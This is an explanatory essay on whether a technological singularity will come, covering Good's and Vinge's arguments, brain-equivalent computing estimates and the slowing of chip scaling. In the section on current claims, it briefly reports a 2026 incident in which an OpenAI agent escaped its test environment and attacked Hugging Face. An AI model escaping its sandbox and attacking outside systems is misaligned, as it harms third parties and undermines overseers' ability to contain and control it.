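# Will computing stall, is the brain more complex than assumed, or will there be a technological singularity?

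## What is the singularity, and what could prevent it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines more intelligent than humans drive change too fast for people to foresee or control. Most writers who expect one think it would come through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of intelligent machines designs a better one. Others doubt that it will happen at all, and two of the older doubts concern hardware. Progress in computing may stop before computers are powerful enough, or the human brain may do far more computing than current models assume, perhaps using cells that most of those models leave out. In the second case, machines would be much further from matching the brain than they seem.

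### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

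Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the factor of two. The factor matters because, if each step up in intelligence costs far more than the last, the explosion may never start.

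Good thought that people would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both, to design an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected the first one to contain a very large artificial neural network. But he also reasoned that because neurons are unreliable, the brain must owe some of its efficiency to redundancy, meaning duplicated work that guards against errors. A computer built from reliable parts might then need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

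### Vinge's singularity

The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress so rapid that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected the word with Good's machine in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and insisted that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, Vinge thought, people would get only a glut of technology that they never properly absorbed.

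Vinge borrowed the term by analogy from mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down, and physics, where it is a place where the rules change profoundly. Vinge (2005) pointed out in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* that nothing has to become infinite. The analogy is that what comes after a technological singularity is harder to know or predict than anything before it.

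Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways the singularity could come about. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his timing on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. Because enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising thinking machines within thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

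That window is still open, and several people who run AI companies say the singularity has already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say we are in the singularity, and the founders of the payments company Stripe date its start to January 1, 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks more cautiously of "the foothills". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech to the International Monetary Fund, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), in which he quotes Vinge and points to AI's new results in mathematics and biology.

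These speakers do not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Clark means a time when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep pace, which could happen even if machines still fall short of people in some respects. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), has a much stricter definition, under which an AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. He was commenting on a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In his view, this was not a singularity because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down.

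In a 2005 talk, Vinge described a "hard takeoff" that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. In a "soft takeoff", the change takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. Disputes over whether the singularity has begun are therefore partly about what the word means. Evidence can still help answer whether machines will surpass people and whether they will then drive runaway progress.

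### Measuring computers and brains

The doubts about hardware concern amounts of computation, which are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations a computer does each second. Because the figures are so large, people usually compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A computer three orders of magnitude faster than another is a thousand times faster, and ten orders of magnitude is a factor of ten billion.

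Neurons are brain cells that send fast electrical pulses and influence other cells through junctions called synapses. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses. The brain also contains about as many glial cells, which support, insulate, defend or regulate neurons. Simple estimates of the brain's computation count the signals that cross synapses each second and assume a few operations per signal. The estimates would be higher if neurons also do elaborate internal processing or if glial cells compute too.

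Brain-equivalent computing means the FLOP/s that a computer would need to perform the tasks a human brain performs. It is defined by tasks because brains do not work by decimal arithmetic, so nobody can measure their speed in FLOP/s directly. Estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The computer need not imitate the brain's neurons. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person without doing so, and simulating in detail the neurons of a person doing long multiplication would take enormously more computing than the multiplication itself.

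### "Can the Singularity be Avoided?"

Vinge's 1993 essay has a section on the doubts, which opens with "Well, maybe it won't happen at all". Its main evidence is a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. As Vinge noted, the participants were not a neutral sample. They generally agreed that minds can exist in things other than living tissue and that algorithms are central to minds, but they argued about how much raw computing power a brain has.

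One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. The majority accepted an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain between 2002 and 2032. A different minority suspected that a single neuron is far more capable than most researchers believed. They relied on a publication by Michael Conrad and colleagues about artificial brains and another by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues that modeled the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a neuron, as a network that computes. If this second minority was right, Vinge wrote, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude.

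If computing power doubles every T years, a computer that falls short by a factor of k catches up after T × log₂(k) years. Suppose it doubles every two years from 1992. A shortfall of three orders of magnitude then takes about 20 years to close, until 2012, and a shortfall of ten takes about 66 years, until 2058. The two minorities disagreed about the brain by a factor of ten million, but with steady growth this changes the date by less than half a century.

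The workshop is weak evidence for either figure. Vinge's source is a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, and he gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the minorities. The minority's case was also a conjecture about the insides of neurons. Vinge does not mention glial cells in his account, so the claim that they add to the brain's computation needs separate evidence.

A delay until 2058 would not prevent the singularity, so to explain how it might never happen, Vinge added a stall in hardware. If the brain really was so far ahead, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a revised version of the essay, gives the reason more plainly than the original: people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvements require. The reasoning seems to be that each generation of chips is more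 complicated than the last, until human engineers can no longer cope without machines that do much of the thinking. Machines far below the human level could not take over that work, so hardware would stop improving, and without better hardware, machines would not become intelligent enough to do it.

The result would be very powerful hardware that nobody could improve. Commercial signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge supposed that people would see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress, much like the future the biologist Gunther Stent predicted in 1969.

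In Vinge's account, the brain's complexity leads to the stall in computing, but the link between them is weak. The amount of computing inside a neuron doesn't directly affect how hard it is to lay out a chip, and software can automate much of engineering without coming close to a human mind. Even if design doesn't fail, chips could stop improving because transistors reach a physical limit, factories become too expensive, or customers no longer want faster machines. It makes more sense to consider the two doubts separately and then see how they combine.

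### The argument as four premises

Good's argument begins with an ultraintelligent machine already in hand. Vinge's essay supplies the road to it. Put together, they come to four premises:

1. To match human intelligence, a machine needs roughly brain-equivalent computing.
2. Hardware will reach that level.
3. Once the hardware exists, the software will follow.
4. The resulting machines will improve themselves, each generation quickly producing a better one.

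Someone who expects computing to stall rejects the second premise, and has to argue that progress will end before hardware is good enough for a singularity. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) attributes the singularity to exponential growth in hardware that continues "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". A limit reached only after that point would not prevent it.

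Someone who thinks the brain is more complex than assumed accepts the first premise but raises the amount of computing that counts as brain-equivalent, which makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Good's remark about redundancy is a reply to this, because it puts the first premise in doubt. If much of what a brain does serves to keep unreliable cells working together, a machine can leave it out. The premise could also fail in the other direction if people write software so inefficient that a machine needs far more computing than a brain does.

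The third premise already worried Vinge in 1993. He thought writing the software would probably be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. By 2005 he had suggested, half in jest, a bleaker possibility, that the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only steady progress in software. Vinge listed symptoms to watch for, including large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that falls behind Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and software too weak to support radical research on new hardware.

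Vinge also mentioned two philosophical objections, but only in passing. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human thought involves something that no computer can compute. If Penrose is right, no amount of ordinary computing will be enough. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however well it performs, does not amount to understanding. This is less of an obstacle, since a machine that only behaved as if it understood could still design its successor.

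Neither doubt about hardware affects the remaining premise, the fourth. Good thought it followed "unquestionably" from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The definition does imply that such a machine could design a better one, but not that the next improvement will come sooner than the last, because the problems may get harder faster than the machines get smarter. Whether they do depends on how quickly returns to research diminish.

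### Four kinds of computing progress

The second premise has a further complication, which is that "progress in computing" can refer to at least four things.

- Transistor density is the number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip. Moore's law, in its usual form, is about the number on a whole chip, which rises mainly because density does.
- Performance per dollar is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of chips buys.
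- Energy efficiency is the number of operations that a chip performs for each unit of energy.
- Total installed computing is the combined speed of all the chips in use.

For decades, smaller transistors raised density, performance per dollar, energy efficiency and total installed computing together, which made it easy to treat them as one trend. But total computing can grow while the other three stand still. If manufacturers could no longer improve their chips in any way, and companies responded by buying ten times as many, total installed computing would rise tenfold, and so would the cost of the chips and the electricity to run them. Such growth can continue only as long as somebody can pay for it and supply the power.

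Anyone who says that computing has stalled therefore needs to say which measure has stalled. The second premise depends on how much computing a developer can afford to bring together in one system, and that amount depends on spending as well as on chips. In his essay, Vinge refers only to "hardware performance curves". He was more careful in his USENIX talk, where he thought that even if hardware and software settled into a lasting equilibrium, some types of hardware, such as memory chips, would very likely keep improving while others leveled off.

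### Why the three possibilities overlap

Computing could stall, the brain could prove more complex than assumed, and a singularity could still happen. Chips might improve more and more slowly, but developers might make up for it by building enough data centers. Neuroscientists might find that glial cells do a great deal of computing, but a singularity might still follow if the developers' software did not work as a brain does.

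The effect of each hardware doubt also depends on the other. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing power than people had assumed, machines will match it about 20 years later than expected if computing power doubles every two years, and about a century later if doubling takes ten years. If growth stops short of the new target, they will never match it. Similarly, a stall matters a great deal if the brain is ten orders of magnitude ahead, but not at all if machines have already caught up. A slowdown would only delay parity, and growth would have to stop completely below the required level to prevent it.

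All three possibilities could also be false. Hardware could keep improving, the brain could be no more complex than the usual models suggest, and AI could surpass human ability in every field, yet each further advance might take as long as the one before. People would then live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves and see fast but steady change instead of a singularity. War or some other disaster could also prevent a singularity, a possibility Vinge took seriously in 2005. Even if computing stalled permanently, a singularity might still be possible, since biologists might find ways to raise human intelligence.

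Vinge (2007) concedes in the opening lines of his speaker's notes for *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that the singularity may not happen. Two years earlier, he had called it "not at all a sure thing", while still judging it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

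## Has progress in computer chips stopped?

Chips are still improving, but shrinking transistors contributes much less than it once did. Transistor density is rising at a fraction of its old pace. Even so, the amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about half each year from 2023 to 2025, mostly because designers used transistors more effectively. Some of those improvements can be repeated only a few more times, and physics limits the rest.

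### How shrinking made chips denser, cheaper and faster

A chip does arithmetic by turning very large numbers of electrical switches, called transistors, on and off. Manufacturers print transistors onto thin discs of silicon. If they halve the length and width of each transistor, four times as many fit into the same area. Each transistor then gets cheaper, as long as a disc costs less than four times as much to process. A smaller transistor also switches faster, because it takes less electric charge to turn it on.

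Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor on a single chip, appeared in November 1971. It had 2,300 transistors and carried out 60,000 instructions per second (Danowitz, Kelley, Mao and colleagues, 2012, *CPU DB*). Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). The number of transistors therefore doubled about 25 times in 51 years, or once every two years, in line with Moore's law. But the H100 also has nearly 70 times the area of the 4004, which measured about 12 square millimeters, so transistor density doubled only about every 2.7 years.

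More transistors would have been little use if each new chip had run hotter than the last. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this, using a method that became known as Dennard scaling. A circuit's power use is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance (how much charge the parts hold at a given voltage), V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency (the number of steps the chip takes each second).

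If engineers shrink every length in a chip by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor, each transistor's capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of 2, while the clock frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. A transistor's switching power is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it halves. The transistor's area also halves. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 40% faster without giving off more heat.

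This stopped working in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and each 60-millivolt cut to that threshold makes even an ideal transistor leak ten times as much current when it is off. The insulating layer inside each transistor was also approaching a few atoms thick, and current leaked through it. With the voltage fixed, each transistor in the example uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat.

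Manufacturers responded by holding clock frequencies down. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry planners had predicted 10 GHz for a generation of chips that reached only 3 to 4 GHz. The H100 runs at 1.83 GHz, about 2,500 times the 4004's frequency, but it has 35 million times as many transistors.

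Manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. That helps only when a program can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. Neural networks suit this well because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications can run at the same time. The end of Dennard scaling has therefore hurt AI less than it has hurt much ordinary software.

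### How much has shrinking slowed?

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, concludes in *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". He plots the average number of transistors on the central processing units (CPUs) released each year from 1975 to 2025, and compares it with a line that doubles every two years. CPUs are the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. He and Zachary Schmidt began collecting the data about five years ago and later merged their collection with work by Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The public version, described in *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026), also covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use.

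Koomey's average is good evidence about typical CPUs but weaker evidence about what manufacturers can make. The average depends on the mix of cheap and expensive models released each year, and manufacturers now put the most transistors into AI chips.

Manufacturers' plans show the slowdown in the most advanced chips. In April 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, presented its roadmap to 2029. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), the A14 manufacturing process will enter production in 2028 and fit about 1.2 times as many transistors into a given area as the N2 process, which entered production in late 2025. If density doubled every two years, it would increase 2.8-fold over that period. At TSMC's planned rate, doubling would take about 11 years.

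A13, due in 2029, is a smaller step still. It reduces every length in A14 by about 3%, which saves 6% of the area. TSMC has a separate series of processes for AI chips, where customers care more about performance than cost. The first of these, A16, is only 7% to 10% denser than the version of N2 it is based on. TSMC has moved A16 from 2026 to 2027 on the roadmap because it expects volume production then. The main new feature of A16 is that it supplies power from the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

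Chip features have shrunk more slowly than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. "A14" stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometers, but nothing important on the chip is that small. In the "3-nanometer" generation, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next is about 48 nanometers, and Ho and colleagues calculate that the transistors on an H100 are on average about 100 nanometers apart. They also cite a 2022 industry roadmap that projected the gate distance would fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037. Parts of that roadmap have since fallen behind schedule, according to the LessWrong essay *the pace of progress 4 years later*. The industry's explanation is partly that better packaging, and designing circuits together with their manufacturing process, have reduced the need to shrink features.

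Imec, a Belgian research center that develops manufacturing methods for the chip industry, expects shrinking to continue for much longer. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the center's roadmap extends to "0.3-nanometer" processes in 2038. Imec expects stacking transistors to become practical at about 0.7 nanometers. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which today sit side by side. Putting one on top of the other saves area even if neither gets smaller.

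However, stacking in pairs can at most double the density, and that gain can't be repeated. Imec's roadmap is a sign that researchers still have ideas for the next twelve years, but it doesn't commit any manufacturer to paying for them. TSMC's plans to 2029 are better evidence about the near future because customers are already designing products around them.

### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

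The evidence on cost is less direct, since manufacturers do not publish their cost per transistor. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said for years that Moore's law is dead, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells chips whose value lies in their design. TSMC plans to avoid the newest lithography machines, which print finer features, until at least 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at the company, calls them "very, very expensive".

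Judging by Nvidia's chips, the price per transistor fell roughly 2.5-fold between 2016 and 2025. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100's 15.3 billion. If the number of transistors per dollar had doubled every two years, the price per transistor would have fallen more than 20-fold.

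These prices include Nvidia's profit margin, which has probably grown, and the price of the fast memory that comes with each chip. The cost of manufacturing a transistor may therefore have fallen by more than 2.5-fold, but matching the old pace would have required a far larger drop.

### Why AI chips keep improving

Growth in performance per dollar has slowed far less than growth in density. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined computing speed of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The analysis covers 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

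The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. These two chips accounted for about 20% of spending at the end of 2024 and nearly 80% a year later. Three years with one such changeover is a short period for judging a trend, but the longer record shows a similar rate. The GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 for 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over a little more than nine years, that is also close to 50% a year.

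Some of the measured growth has nothing to do with better chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so the same chip became about 25% better value once inflation is included. There are also several possible sources of error:

- The performance figures are the peak speeds on specification sheets. Real programs run more slowly, often because the chip is waiting for data.
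- Epoch AI uses one representative price per chip, although large customers may pay less and buyers in restricted markets may pay more.
- The prices cover chips and not the servers, networks and buildings they need.
- Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch AI counts only what they pay to have them made. This flatters their chips in comparison with Nvidia's.

The confidence interval reflects the scatter of the quarterly figures around the trend, so it does not cover errors of this kind. But these errors would have to be large and keep growing to make a near-stall look like 49% a year.

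Performance per dollar can double in less than two years, even though transistors are getting cheaper slowly, mainly because chips get more computing out of each transistor. Nvidia's figures show roughly how much each factor contributed to the 37-fold gain between the P100 and the GB300. Cheaper transistors account for a factor of about 2.5, and more computing per transistor accounts for the other factor of about 15. A little of that second factor comes from higher clock frequencies, and most of it from design and simpler number formats.

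The biggest change in design was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. Ordinary circuits need a new instruction to be fetched and decoded for each small piece of arithmetic, while one tensor core instruction covers many multiplications. Nvidia's V100 chip from 2017 performs 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary circuits and 120 trillion on its tensor cores.

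Chips have also become faster at ordinary arithmetic. In a separate analysis of chip specifications, Epoch AI finds that 16-bit performance grew by 36% a year. Tensor cores and new number formats added further gains. The table's figures for Nvidia's main data-center chips come from the same analysis.

| Chip | Year | Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Fastest 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) |
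|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.5 | 19 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 120 |
| A100 | 2020 | 19 | 310 |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 |

Ordinary arithmetic became about 8 times faster, and the fastest 16-bit arithmetic about 130 times faster. The 8-fold figure understates what smaller transistors made possible, because Nvidia chose to use many of its extra transistors for tensor cores.

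Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, so chips can run them using shorter numbers. The circuit needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so in principle a 4-bit multiplier needs only a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 16-bit one. Epoch AI's measure of performance partly adjusts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher.

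The third source of improvement is packaging, which means connecting several pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, close to the most that a lithography machine can print at once. Each Blackwell chip joins two pieces of about that size. Nvidia makes them with a variant of the manufacturing process it used for the H100, so smaller transistors contributed very little to the jump in performance per dollar in 2024 and 2025.

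Packaging also brings memory closer to the circuits that use it, which saves energy. Ho and colleagues list typical energy use as about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation and about 5,000 for fetching a single bit from external memory. Moving one bit can therefore take as much energy as about 30 calculations.

None of these methods can continue forever. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Tensor cores have removed much of the overhead of ordinary circuits, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 still uses roughly ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs, and any real chip will need some of those extra transistors. Packaging more silicon together raises performance per dollar only if the whole system is cheaper than separate chips. AI chips may well see several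 more years of rapid gains from better design, but eventually they will depend on better transistors again.

### The ceiling for present chip technology

Physicists and engineers have proposed many limits to computing. The most relevant one for the next few decades is energy efficiency, because a chip that wastes less energy costs less to run and can do more before it overheats. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that CMOS chips could ever reach. CMOS is the present type of chip, named after the complementary pairs of transistors in its circuits.

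They begin with the two main ways a chip uses energy, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy for one operation is then:

energy per switch × number of switches + wire capacitance × voltage²

For each quantity, they estimate a range for the best value engineers might achieve. A 4-bit operation might take between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches, each using between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The voltage might fall from about 0.7 volts today to between 0.1 and 0.6. They then repeatedly draw random values from these ranges to get a distribution of results. The middle estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Assuming a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy, this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

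One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of about five, so the true ceiling could easily be 40 times the H100's efficiency or 1,000 times. The energy used in the wires depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would by itself cut it 49-fold. But Dennard scaling ended because voltage is difficult to lower. Circuits can run at very low voltages if they run slowly, and Markov cites estimates that such circuits may use 100 times less energy. A developer would then need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

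Chips might reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s. A 200-fold improvement is about 7.6 doublings, so if efficiency doubles every three years from 2023, chips will reach the ceiling in about 2046. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of GPUs doubled every 2.7 years over the preceding decade and a half, and at that rate the date is about 2044.

More recent manufacturing plans point to a slower pace. TSMC says that A14 chips will use 25% to 30% less power than N2 chips at the same speed. If better transistors alone delivered this every three years, efficiency would double only every six or seven years. Chips would then not reach the ceiling until the late 2060s or the 2070s, because they would improve less each year. To keep up the old rate, more than half of the improvement would have to come from better chip design.

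The limit on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 at full power for five years cost about $3,000 in electricity at American industrial prices, compared with $30,000 for the chip, so chips can become much cheaper before electricity is the main expense. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year while efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the two costs would be equal after about 16 years. After that, cheaper chips would reduce the total cost less and less, and once efficiency stopped improving, the cost of a calculation would depend mostly on the price of electricity.

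### Landauer's minimum

A second limit is much further away. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be either 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Two possible states have become one, so the disorder of the memory has decreased, and according to the second law of thermodynamics the disorder of the surroundings must increase by at least as much. The least heat that can do this is:

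k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (298 kelvins), the result is about 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Today's chips are still far above this limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. That comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, since each operation involves switching thousands of transistors. The energy of a single switch is a fairer measure. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis puts this at about 50,000 kT for the end of the industry's roadmap of the time, including a typical length of wire. That is nearly five orders of magnitude above the minimum. According to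 a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), an October 2026 MIT Technology Review analysis of computing's limits puts current chips less than six orders of magnitude above the minimum.

Reliable chips could not run at Landauer's minimum energy, because heat makes electrons move at random and a switch using so little energy would often flip by accident. DeBenedictis puts the energy needed for dependable operation at 40 to 100 kT. Ho and colleagues likewise allow one or two extra orders of magnitude for reliability, which is one reason their efficiency ceiling is far below Landauer's.

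Landauer's limit applies only to computations that erase information, and in principle a computer doesn't have to erase any. When an ordinary computer adds 3 and 5, it keeps the 8 and discards the two numbers. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, proposed a machine that keeps enough of a record to work backward. As Works in Progress' *computers of the future* describes it, the machine computes its result, copies the answer and then reverses every step, recovering the energy instead of releasing it as heat.

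Reversible computing is harder in practice. Markov mentions superconducting circuits that used less than Landauer's minimum at 4 kelvins, but they apparently could not scale to useful sizes. He also notes that wires and the amplifiers along them use 30% to 60% of the energy in ordinary chips, so much of the loss would remain even if the logic were reversible.

### Lloyd's "ultimate laptop"

The loosest limits come from fundamental physics alone. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) considers how fast a computer could be if it were limited only by the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity. Its example is a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". Quantum mechanics limits the rate at which a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another to 2E / πħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If all of the laptop's mass is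 available as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the maximum rate is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 35 orders of magnitude fewer than Lloyd's laptop. If speed doubled every two years, closing that gap would take more than 230 years. But nobody could build Lloyd's laptop. With all its mass converted to energy, it would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which would have to be contained to keep it from exploding. The calculation shows that fundamental physics will not stop computing this century. It gives no reason to think that engineers can get close to the limit, and Markov regards bounds of this type as too loose to constrain practical computers.

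### Can engineers get around the limits?

Past predictions of limits are a reason for caution. Charles Seitz (1984), in *Physics Today*, thought that fundamental limits might allow transistors to shrink by another factor of 10, "but probably not a factor of 100". Intel's 80286, a leading processor of the time, had about 134,000 transistors on roughly 49 square millimeters, an average of about 19 micrometers apart. On the H100 they are 0.1 micrometers apart, nearly 200 times closer. But Seitz correctly warned that wiring the smaller transistors together could use up much of the benefit. Wires now account for a large share of a chip's delay and energy use.

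Markov argues that many limits seem firm only because people overlook the assumptions behind them. His best example is lithography. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength, and the usual formula implies that 193-nanometer lasers cannot print features smaller than about 69 nanometers. Manufacturers nevertheless used them for processes from 45 down to 14 nanometers. They calculated how the light would blur, then distorted the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image had the right shape.

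Leakage is another case. In the early 2000s, industry planners expected leakage current to become the largest part of a processor's power use within the decade. Engineers then redesigned the transistor as an upright fin with the gate wrapped around it, which controls the current much better. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that leakage made up less than 2% of the energy.

But engineers do not always find a way around a limit. Clock frequencies stalled in 2004 and have not resumed their old growth since. The industry turned to running more circuits in parallel, but that has its own limit, which Markov considers one of the few reasonably tight ones. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and they have farther to go in a larger machine. If a calculation takes T steps on a single processor, a flat arrangement of any number of processors still needs at least about the cube root of T steps,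 and a three-dimensional one needs the fourth root. For a trillion steps, these are roughly 10,000 and 1,000. Stacking chips therefore helps, though less than one might hope, and removing heat from the middle of a stack is difficult.

Ho and colleagues explicitly limit their estimated ceiling to digital chips that represent information by electric charge, discard the energy of each switch as heat, and keep memory separate from logic. Researchers are working on alternatives to all of these features, including analog circuits, magnetic and optical signals, reversible logic, and memory that also performs arithmetic. In 2014, Markov judged that ordinary chips, though their progress was slowing, were still improving faster than their most promising rivals. As of 2026, TSMC's roadmap to 2029 still includes only ordinary silicon transistors.

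## How long can AI computing grow by building more data centers?

Companies can probably keep expanding AI computing quickly for another two or three years, since many of the data centers that will open by then are already under construction. After that, keeping up the present pace would require spending far more than $1 trillion a year, and the largest cloud companies already spend more than their businesses bring in. If investors stop paying for further increases, AI computing will keep growing, but only about as fast as chips improve.

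### Why AI computing has outrun chips

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Performance per dollar improved by only about 50% a year, so developers made up most of the difference by spending more. The cost of training a leading model rose 3.5-fold a year.

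Part of that money went on keeping chips busy for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year. The growth in training compute therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

2.5 (more chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (better value per dollar) ≈ 5

The first factor measures chips by their cost. Only the last factor depends on better chips, and it accounts for less than a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

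The world's supply of AI computing has grown more slowly than the computing used in the largest training runs. The combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

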